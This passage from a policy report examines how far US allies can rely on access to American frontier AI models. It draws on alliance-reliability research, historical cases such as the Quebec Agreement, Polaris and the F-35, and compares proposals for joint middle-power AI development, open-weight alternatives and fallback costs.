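Independence is the weakest assumption, because one export rule or one hostile administration could affect every release. In the extreme case, a single decision settles all five and has a 20 per cent chance of going against the ally. The ally would then have an 80 per cent chance of uninterrupted access, compared with 33 per cent if the risks were independent, but its chance of losing all five models would rise from about 0.03 per cent to 20 per cent. The real risk probably lies between these two cases. A dispute with one developer may leave the others' models available, so using two suppliers offers some protection, but much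 less if both are American and the next order covers the whole industry.

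## What earlier technology-sharing alliances show

The interruptions of 2026 are too few to show how far an ally can rely on Washington, but political scientists have theories about when an ally's promises are credible and some data on how often states have kept them. There are also several earlier cases in which the United States shared a sensitive technology with allies or stopped sharing it.

### Why an ally might believe a promise

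Leaders can easily make promises they don't intend to keep, so an ally needs some other reason to believe them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can provide one. A leader can *tie hands* by making the promise harder to break later, for example by making it in public so that voters will punish a retreat. Or a leader can *sink costs* by spending money now on something, such as moving troops, that would be a waste if the promise were empty.

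Let c be the burden on a state of keeping its promise to an ally, v the value it places on helping that ally, and p the penalty for breaking the promise. The state keeps its promise if v + p is greater than c. Tying hands raises p, so it can change the decision. Sinking costs changes none of the three, because the money is gone whether or not the state keeps its promise. It can only persuade the ally that v is high, since a state that cared little would not have spent the money.

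In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. He concedes that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. For AI, a law that guaranteed licences to allies would tie the US government's hands, while an American data centre on allied soil would be a sunk cost. But a company would usually pay for the data centre, so it would be little evidence of the government's intentions.

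Reiter (2025), in *Introduction: Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that governments tie their hands as often as this theory's supporters think. He argues that leaders prefer flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. A software licence carries lower stakes, so governments might be more willing to bind themselves over AI, but there is no sign of this in the coalition texts of 2025 and 2026.

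*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains why allies hesitate to commit. They fear *abandonment*, in which a partner fails to help when needed, and *entrapment*, in which a partner pulls them into its own quarrels. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. An ally that builds its hospitals' systems around American models has reason to fear abandonment. It could show its loyalty by joining American export controls against China, but that would draw it into a dispute it might have avoided. For Washington, the nearest equivalent to entrapment is having to keep supplying a model it now considers dangerous.

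Snyder also observes that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one works better against an enemy. The vague wording of the Pax Silica texts therefore suits the United States if it wants favours from members. But he adds that a stronger ally can depend on its partners indirectly. In the Cold War, the United States needed to keep Soviet power contained, even though it did not need Western Europe to defend it. An ally that would otherwise buy AI from China may still matter to Washington, even if it supplies nothing scarce.

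### How often states keep alliance promises

Studies from around 1980 found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of these states had never promised to join. A treaty may apply only to a named enemy or a particular region, or require only neutrality. They compared each state's behaviour with its obligations and found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time.

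A promise of military help counted as honoured if the ally fought on its partner's side, and as violated if it stayed out or fought against its partner. A promise of neutrality counted as honoured if the ally stayed neutral or went further and fought alongside its partner. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found a similar rate for 1816 to 1944. States were more likely to break a promise after a change in their power or in how they made policy. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to do so, which she attributes to their facing milder consequences. The United States is a democracy, which should reassure its allies, but it is also a major power whose AI policy changes quickly.

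The record since 1945 looks much worse. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found a compliance rate of 50 per cent. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives their rate for defence pacts alone as 41 per cent. Her figures imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 such commitments before 1945 and only 6 of 43 afterwards, and on this measure the United States honoured none of its commitments in the later period.

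Storm shows why the American record should alarm America's allies less than it might. It rests on just five tests, two of which come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships, but the data still record a violation because American forces did not join the war. The data also exclude alliances that deter an attack, so NATO's main success does not count. Using updated data, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances of several states, but trace that result to a few closely related cases.

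None of these rates is a good forecast of access to AI, because an invasion is rare and hard to miss, while a government can delay a model by a few weeks without admitting it. The research is more useful for showing that the estimate of allies' reliability rises from a quarter to three-quarters when they are judged only on what they promised. By that standard, the United States probably broke no coalition promise in June 2026, because it had promised so little.

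### The atomic bomb

Britain began its atomic bomb project, Tube Alloys, in 1941, a year before the American Manhattan Project, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in Quebec to combine the work. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) states that duplicating large plants would waste wartime resources and that the United States was bearing far more of the expense. Each side promised not to use the weapon against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain contributed early research and some of its best scientists.

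Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944. They agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after the war with Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to a U.S. State Department paper. Few promises in the 2026 texts are as clear. But Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the agreement.

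The Quebec Agreement's legal form was weak, at least in Washington. Britain's treaty register lists it as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signature (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States*, 1943), but Britain did not publish the text until 1954. In the United States it was a secret agreement by the president that most of Congress did not know about. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign state. Senator McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would not have proposed the ban if he had known of the agreement.

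Britain still had some leverage because it shared control of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo that the American programme needed. In January 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted on the use of the bomb, and most of that ore for two years, in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks on a fuller exchange collapsed after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union.

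Cooperation returned once Britain had less need of it. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, so it could now offer weapon designs worth comparing, which it could not have done in 1946. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made Americans keener to pool scientific effort. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to allow exchanges with allies that had made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement is a published treaty that rests on an act of Congress and is still in force.

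A state that loses access to a frontier model would struggle to copy this recovery. The British spent six years building a bomb that worked much like the American one, and it was still useful when they finished. A state that spent six years matching the best model of 2026 would be far behind the frontier. British scientists also came home from the Manhattan Project knowing a good deal about how to build a bomb, whereas using a closed model teaches someone almost nothing about how to train one. Finally, the US government owned its bombs, so officials could share what they knew once Congress changed the law, but a company could refuse to sell its model even if Congress lifted every control on it.

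### Skybolt and Polaris

In 1960 President Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, a missile launched from bombers, if its development succeeded. Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile and let American submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland, although the base was not formally a condition of the sale. In November 1962 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned the British that he was likely to cancel Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. He had not broken the agreement, because the sale depended on the missile's success, but Britain had given up Blue Streak because it expected to get Skybolt.

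In December 1962, at Nassau in the Bahamas, President Kennedy offered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan the submarine-launched Polaris missile. Britain agreed to assign the submarines to NATO but kept the right to use them alone when its supreme national interests were at stake. The sales agreement of April 1963 covered price, equipment and support, and Britain paid an extra 5 per cent towards the cost of development. The two governments later extended the agreement to cover Trident, which Britain still uses.

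Macmillan had little to trade by then. His best argument was that Britain had cancelled Blue Streak because it trusted the United States, and that abandoning Britain would damage the alliance and perhaps bring down his government. The argument worked because Kennedy wanted to keep Macmillan as a partner and had a suitable replacement missile to offer. An ally that has let its fallback lapse could make the same argument about AI, but the president at the time might not accept it.

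Officials cancelled Skybolt and issued the June directive for American reasons, and the harm to allies was a side effect in both cases. But Kennedy could order the US Navy to supply Polaris instead, while a president who wanted to make up for a withdrawn model would need a company's cooperation. A model may also be much easier to replace. Britain did not launch its first Polaris patrol until 1968, but many customers of one AI company can switch to another's product within days, unless the government has restricted both.

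### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

Under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, Australia, New Zealand and the United States each promised to act to meet a common danger in line with its constitutional processes. Storm finds this wording in almost all bilateral American defence treaties. In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The US Navy would not say which ships carried them, so in early 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan.

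After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, the United States stopped most joint exercises with it and cut the flow of intelligence. In August 1986 the United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand, which made the ban law the following year. New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes, so a state can keep its formal place in an intelligence partnership and still receive less intelligence.

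New Zealand had little that the United States needed. It offered port visits, a small military and listening posts in the South Pacific. It repaired the relationship slowly, partly by sending troops to Afghanistan. The two governments signed declarations on cooperation in 2010 and 2012, but these did not restore the treaty obligations. An American warship visited again in 2016. New Zealand never repealed its law, so the United States eventually accepted the policy that had caused the break.

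A state that lost access to AI for a quarter of a century would miss many generations of models. The United States imposed no trade sanctions during its dispute with New Zealand, and New Zealanders kept buying American software. But in June 2026 an American security measure directly affected private customers, so an ally in a similar dispute today could lose much more than exercises and intelligence reports.

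### Licence exemptions under AUKUS

The most recent case is perhaps the most useful. In December 2023 Congress directed the State Department to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from most arms export licences if it found their export controls comparable to American ones. The department did so in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. The Commerce Department had already eased its own export rules for both countries in April.

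Australia and Britain offered changes to their own systems. Australia, for example, made it an offence to pass certain controlled technology to many foreign citizens without a permit, even inside Australia. The US exemption is a published regulation, so a company can check whether it applies. It covers only approved users in the three countries, and a separate list excludes especially sensitive technologies. The State Department can amend that list, but it would have to do so publicly.

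An official who wanted to exempt allies from AI controls could copy much of this, especially the approved users. But nobody can list a frontier model before it exists, and officials would be tempted to put the most capable models straight on the excluded list. The 2024 easing did not help British or Australian users of Fable 5, because the Commerce Department's letter created a new licence requirement for every foreign national. An exemption for AI would have to cover future controls as well as existing ones to be worth much.

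### The Joint Strike Fighter

The Joint Strike Fighter programme produced the F-35, a combat aircraft that the American company Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in allied countries. Eight partners joined the United States in developing it, in three tiers that reflected their financial contributions. Britain, alone in the top tier, contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third. A partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and when it got its aircraft.

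The partners in the F-35 program signed memorandums of understanding, which are less formal than treaties. In 2006 Britain threatened to buy a different aircraft unless it could operate and maintain the F-35 independently. It stayed after receiving assurances, but in 2009 an American official said that no partner would get the full source code. The partners own their aircraft but depend on the United States for software updates and many spare parts.

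In July 2019 Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system, and the United States removed it from the F-35 programme for fear that the system would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey had paid well over $1 billion, and its companies made more than 900 parts. The Pentagon estimated that replacing those suppliers would cost at least $500 million. Because they were hard to replace, it kept buying some Turkish parts for a few more years, but Turkey received no aircraft.

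AI resembles the F-35 in that both involve American companies and software that needs updating. But an F-35 should fly for decades and is useful even when outdated, while a partner cut off from a model on American servers can no longer use it at all. The Pentagon also pays for most F-35s and can tell Lockheed Martin what to build, whereas AI companies earn much of their money from private customers and set their own release plans.

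### A joint AI project modelled on the fighter

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, made public in July 2025), Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to train frontier models. Its members would be the US government, leading Western AI and chip companies, and democratic allies such as the UK, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield rejects the more common comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has far greater military uses and the risk of theft is too high to include rivals such as China. He prefers the F-35 fighter jet program as a model, though he acknowledges its notorious delays and cost overruns.

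The proposal starts from the cost of training, which allies and companies would share. Belfield expected that by 2030 a leading training run might need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, at a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies would also bring chips, energy and skilled people, and their involvement would make it harder for one government to misuse the technology or prepare a surprise attack with it. He compared the expense to that of the F-35 and put the fighter's initial research and development at $400 billion, but that figure is closer to American estimates for developing and buying the whole US fleet.

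The project would grow in stages. The partners would first agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance, since governments buy too slowly to compete for the current one. They would then build a computing cluster and train a model, with risk assessments throughout. If the pilot worked, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. Private developers could join it or make do with smaller models. In a final stage, the partnership could share some information with adversaries to reassure them that it had no secret training runs.

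Belfield offers two ways to distribute a finished model. Users in member states could reach it through a central API, which protects better against theft but would let the partnership cut them off. The partnership could also send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and serve local users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous purposes. He does not apply the fighter programme's three tiers to AI, though he expects the United States to have the greatest access and the largest benefits.

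The security demands are severe. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, in which only the top two levels protect against a determined state. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third level. Reaching the top level could mean intrusive vetting, windowless workrooms, limits on foreign travel and a ban on personal devices, all of which would slow the research and make it harder to recruit staff. Allies already meet strict American requirements in the Five Eyes and AUKUS, but Belfield accepts that each additional partner could give spies another way in.

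Belfield also concedes that Washington "may simply not want to share" access or benefits with anyone. He replies that the United States would then have to pay for a more expensive and difficult project alone. That is persuasive only if the government is paying. As long as private companies can finance frontier AI themselves, Washington gets the models without allied money and has less reason to share them. He ranks the allied project first of three options for legitimacy and safety but last for feasibility, behind private and purely national projects.

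Even if Washington agreed, members would probably get a weaker promise than the project's name suggests. Belfield thinks voting would risk deadlock, so he expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. An ally that relied on the central API could therefore face another June 2026, this time after helping to pay for the model. An ally that held the weights would be safer, but it would still need the partnership's next model. In the later stages it might have no other supplier, because the plan would bring most or all of the leading Western developers into the same project.

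## What members can offer, withhold or build without the United States

Belfield's project would work only if Washington wanted what its allies could offer, and Pax Silica depends on a similar exchange. Members supply things that American AI companies need, such as chipmaking machines, memory, minerals, energy and capital. In return they hope for investment, orders and access to American technology. The Atlantic Council reports that signatories get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, but that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the export packages the Commerce Department promotes. On that evidence, Washington is mainly offering members help with buying American products.

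### What five suppliers could withhold

A supplier's bargaining power depends on how scarce its product is, how long the United States would need to replace it, and what the supplier would lose by withholding it. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65 per cent of the world market. Many states therefore have something scarce to offer, but few could bear the losses from withholding it.

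The Netherlands is home to ASML, which has a near-monopoly on lithography machines. ASML took about two decades to bring its most advanced type to mass production, so an American rival would probably need ten years or more. But machines already in factories would keep working, so an embargo would take effect slowly unless ASML also stopped servicing them. Most of the advanced machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt two other partners before it hurt Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips. ASML also makes a key component in California, which gives Washington an easy way to retaliate.

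Taiwan makes most of the world's leading processors. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, took more than four years to go from announcing its first advanced factory in Arizona to volume production there, even with its own expertise. Replacing the island's whole output would take much longer. Taiwan probably has the scarcest product of the five but the least freedom to withhold it, because TSMC earns most of its revenue from North American customers and Taiwan would need American help if China attacked.

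Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, lead in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and determines how much of a model one chip can hold. The American company Micron also makes it, so the United States could expand an existing producer's output, although a new memory factory takes several years to build. South Korea's largest export is chips, and the country relies on American troops to deter North Korea.

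Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and some production machinery for chipmaking. In 2019 it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and some Japanese producers lost business. South Korea replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year but stayed largely dependent on Japan for the most advanced light-sensitive coatings. Replacing Japanese supplies could therefore take anywhere from a year to many years, depending on the material.

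Australia has mineral reserves, as well as land and energy for data centres. Refining capacity outside China is scarcer than ore, because China refines almost 90 per cent of rare earths. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade even if other countries build refineries. That dependence makes Australia valuable to Washington, but withholding ore would mostly strengthen China and drive away the customers who might finance Australia's own refineries. Australia's land and energy are easier to replace, since many countries are competing to host data centres.

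Other members' contributions are useful but harder to threaten to withhold. At least three members have committed money from sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council. Britain attracted $23.6 billion of venture capital in 2025, as much as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain combined. It also has expertise in testing models, which CAISI (2026) drew on for the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Britain would gain little by refusing such work, because Britain's AISI needs access to models more than the Americans need a second opinion.

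### Whether supplies buy access

The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 23 June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable. The Netherlands signed too, but its strong position in the chip supply chain through ASML did not automatically restore Dutch users' access. Three days later, Washington partly restored Mythos 5, but approved only American organisations. The access the EU had negotiated was meant for ENISA, its cyber security agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

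A threat to withhold something might still help a member win concessions in a negotiation. No member is known to have made such a threat in June, so nobody has tested what one would achieve. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that American officials did not seriously consider the effects on allies. If he is right, the allies' leverage had no chance to work, because leverage can deter only officials who consider how allies will react. A right to be consulted would therefore make an ally's existing leverage more useful.

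The German Marshall Fund argues that no credible export control regime for frontier AI can work without countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This is persuasive for chips, since China could otherwise buy Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, but much less so for models on American servers, which the Commerce Department switched off without anyone's help. An ally would have to link chip controls to model access, for example by offering stricter controls on sales to China in return for more secure access to models.

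Governments seem to be hedging instead. A.J. Bhadelia, head of global government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica and work with American technology where they could, but "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that decision, but the EU's behaviour fits Bhadelia's account. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration shortly after adopting a package of measures on technological sovereignty, including a new law to support European chipmaking.

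### Bargaining together

A state with a near-monopoly can make its product scarce on its own, but it needs partners to help it withstand the American reaction, for example by replacing lost orders. States whose products have substitutes benefit when the other suppliers join them in withholding, because the United States then cannot switch to another supplier.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" for a joint AI project. If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the members would restrict supplies of lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian states had joined, memory. He thinks this could work because the threat would also affect Nvidia, which needs those inputs and has influence in Washington. The members would ask only that Nvidia keep selling to them.

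Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) rejects open threats because they would invite the confrontation that a sensible strategy should avoid. It recommends organising mutual dependence better, so that it encourages restraint on both sides. But dependence restrains Washington only if officials think someone might exploit it. Threats also give the United States a reason to build its own supply. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that a bottleneck will "evaporate" if the United States rebuilds the capacity at home, and advises allies to modernise their factories so that American developers keep wanting to work with them.

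The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they grow. The group would cost little and threaten nobody, but the United States would still make the final decision.

Even this much unity is difficult. EU members compete over where to put computing power and which country's company should lead, and France at first opposed joining Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer, according to Brookings. Washington can exploit such divisions by making separate deals with members. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that other members could count on the British to refuse.

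Leicht considers Britain, Japan and South Korea unlikely to join reliably because they need American security guarantees. Without those three and Taiwan, a coalition would still have Dutch chipmaking machines and Australian minerals, but it would lack leading processors and memory.

Members would also have to expect retaliation from the United States. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and tariffs under Section 232, an American law that allows them on national security grounds. It also describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, from the State Department to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity statement. According to the draft, a state cannot both sign the Pax Silica Declaration and belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target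 was WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, but the draft does not name China and could equally cover a project by Europe and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

### Joint development by middle powers

Belfield, who prefers a project led by the United States, considers what allies could do if Washington excluded them. The allies could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield thinks that moving these resources out of a purely American project would at least slow that project relative to China. He admits that the alternative has credibility problems too.

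*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, with a few core research sites and computing power spread among the members. States would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive licences to the resulting models. The paper argues for pooling the cost of training a model because that cost is the same however many countries share it. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. The plan also relies on talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many of the 87 presumably already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

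Leicht proposes something closer to a state-backed company. Its founders would run it like an American AI developer, and a senior official from each member state would handle relations with governments. Members would commit most of their funding and infrastructure in advance and could not take it back if they left. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founding members, and that the company might deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch.

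Under the Brookings proposal, members would leave general-purpose models mostly to others and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where buyers care who controls the product. The main tool would be government purchasing, on which EU public bodies spend roughly €2 trillion a year. Members would promise each other's suppliers a fixed share of certain purchases. A company with a guaranteed order can borrow against it, as Airbus did with early orders for its aircraft. Each member's access to shared computing power would depend on its contributions, and a supermajority would decide how to divide it.

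The costs look very different at first.

| Proposal | What members would build | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Joint frontier project without the United States | €100 billion over five to seven years, as a starting point |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Frontier models from shared facilities | In 2028, $6.6 billion for one training run and $20.6 billion for one computing cluster |
| Leicht | A complete frontier AI company | About $500 billion over four years |
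| Brookings | AI for industry and critical infrastructure | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |

Abecassis and colleagues give the price of a single leading training run and a single cluster, whereas Leicht includes experiments, staff and several years of expansion. His total includes $275–300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for payments to keep the support of voters and industries, such as electricity subsidies. He warns that his numbers could be far off but thinks the order of magnitude is right. He reportedly expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

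The lower figures assume that costs keep growing at their past rate. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, but note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion. They also counted on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Brookings now expects the first around mid-2028 and says at most €10 billion of public money is on offer, down from an ambition of €20 billion. On the figures that Abecassis and colleagues use, the other G7 countries together had only about 7 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in October 2025.

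All these projects would still need American chips. Noetra, a Japanese industrial AI venture that Brookings recommends as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Joint development would shift members' dependence from American models to American chips. That is some improvement, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, but a project that has to expand every year would soon be held back by the lack of new ones.

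Smaller proposals avoid some of these difficulties. Public AI (2025) promotes an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory shared by countries that have none of their own. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* suggests a 36-month programme in which a few middle powers would run pilots in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats. The pilots could teach governments to work together at modest cost, but they would not replace a frontier model.

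### National models and combined systems

*Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the UAE among the countries trying to build "sovereign" AI. South Korea has perhaps made the most progress. Its science ministry reports that the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. None of the South Korean models matched the best American or Chinese systems.

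Leicht argues that a national model which stays a few months behind the frontier has little strategic value. If the United States withholds its best models, the national model is too weak, and if it does not, importing is cheaper. This argument does not account for temporary interruptions, like the 18-day one in June. A somewhat weaker model can keep a tax office running for that long, and Leicht accepts that such models suit confidential data and tasks that do not need frontier capability.

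Another approach is to combine models that are already available. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, launched Fugu and Fugu Ultra on 22 June, ten days after the American directive. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu as a language model trained to pass work to more powerful models from other companies. The developers ran each of those models on a large set of problems with known answers and trained Fugu to predict which would do best on a new request. They then refined its choices on longer programming jobs. The basic version sends each request to one model, while Fugu Ultra can divide a task among several and combine their work.

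Sakana AI's claim in *Sakana Fugu* that Fugu offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" is too strong. The table of scores in The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) compares Fugu with the models underneath it, Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, which are all American. A US export order against one developer would leave Fugu with the other two models, but an order against the whole US industry could leave it with almost none.

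The performance gains are also uneven. Sakana reports that Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 on a software engineering test, compared with 69.2 for Opus 4.8, the best of the three, but that its lead on a set of very hard academic questions was 0.2 points. Early users generally liked it for reviewing code, but the AI researcher Ethan Mollick called it "incredibly slow" and found the results worse than Fable's. Fugu looks like a sensible way to avoid depending on one company. It would offer more protection from Washington if its pool included enough open-weight models, which Sakana says it plans to add.

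### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is the only one of these alternatives that gives an ally near-frontier quality immediately, in a copy the US government cannot switch off. Its usefulness depends largely on how far it lags behind the closed models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks, was four to seven months behind closed models on those tasks. It performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for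 earlier open models.

American government tests have produced broadly similar results. NIST reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as a closed model from December 2025. But the gap may not be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

The true lag could be longer, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch AI's average to nearly eight months. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. Interconnects adds that standard tests use very simple software around the model, whereas programmers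 use the elaborate tools that developers train their models to work with.

A lag of four or even eight months matters little for routine work, and these models can be cheap to run. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a ranking that placed GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. But cyber defenders face attackers who can download the same models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A defender with only that model would have no advantage over the attacker.

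Chinese models also bring risks. NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. A ministry would need to add its own protections and test the model for hidden weaknesses. Brookings expects some regulators and insurers to reject a Chinese system in critical infrastructure whatever its price. Non-Chinese open models may have restrictive licences, and Abecassis and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military uses. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as the models become more dangerous.

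### What a fallback is worth

A government can estimate how much to spend on a fallback by multiplying the yearly chance of a cut-off by the loss it would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 30 per cent and the loss would be $200 million. The expected loss is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million a year, so a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to that amount each year.

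Few fallbacks would prevent all of the loss from a cut-off. An open-weight model that prevented 70 per cent of it would be worth up to $42 million a year. A contract with a second American developer might be just as good as the original service when it was available, but it would be worth only $30 million if half of all cut-offs affected both companies. In this example the open-weight model would be the better buy, despite being weaker, because Washington could not switch it off.

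Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for domestic infrastructure is tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A system that cost $200 million and lasted five years would cost $40 million a year before electricity, staff and repairs. It would roughly break even if it prevented the whole loss and cost less than $20 million a year to run. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as people do for insurance, if a cut-off could close hospitals or leave a power grid undefended.

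A joint frontier company is much harder to justify by the same arithmetic. Leicht's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 30 per cent, members would need to expect each cut-off to cost them about $417 billion to justify that spending as insurance alone. The threshold is lower in practice because the company might earn revenue and would belong to the states that paid for it. But members would still have to believe either that it could succeed as a business or that losing American models would be as damaging as a severe recession.

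## How membership affects the credibility of national AI strategies

Most allied governments have a national AI strategy, a plan for how the country will use, build and regulate AI. Most of these plans rely on American models. A strategy is credible, as the term is used here, if the government can still meet its goals when its assumptions about access to foreign AI turn out to be wrong.

By this definition, a modest plan can be more credible than an ambitious one. A government that wants to speed up its paperwork can still use a stored open-weight model after a cut-off, but one that promises to defend the power grid with the best cyber model needs continued access to that model. The definition also leaves out how likely a cut-off is. A coalition that makes cut-offs rarer makes a strategy more likely to succeed, but it makes the strategy more credible only if membership also helps the country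 cope when access ends.

Four questions help to apply the definition: which models the strategy assumes will be available, who can withdraw them, what fallback the government has paid for, and what influence membership brings. The answer to the second is nearly the same everywhere, because either the developer or the US government can withdraw an American model. Countries differ more on the other three.

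### Britain's plan for leverage

British ministers do not aim for self-sufficiency in AI. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas of national priority. The best models are mostly American for now, and she said Britain would keep using the best technology because its public services and economy need it.

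Four days after the June cut-off, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, according to Hansard. Of this, £500 million was for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips. Kendall had announced the fund and promised the hardware plan in April, so neither was a response to the cut-off.

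Kendall, the minister, described sovereignty as leverage over parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot do without, and calculated that 5 per cent of the AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue by the early 2030s. A market share that large might give Washington a reason to treat Britain well, but it would not help a hospital that lost access to its AI model before then.

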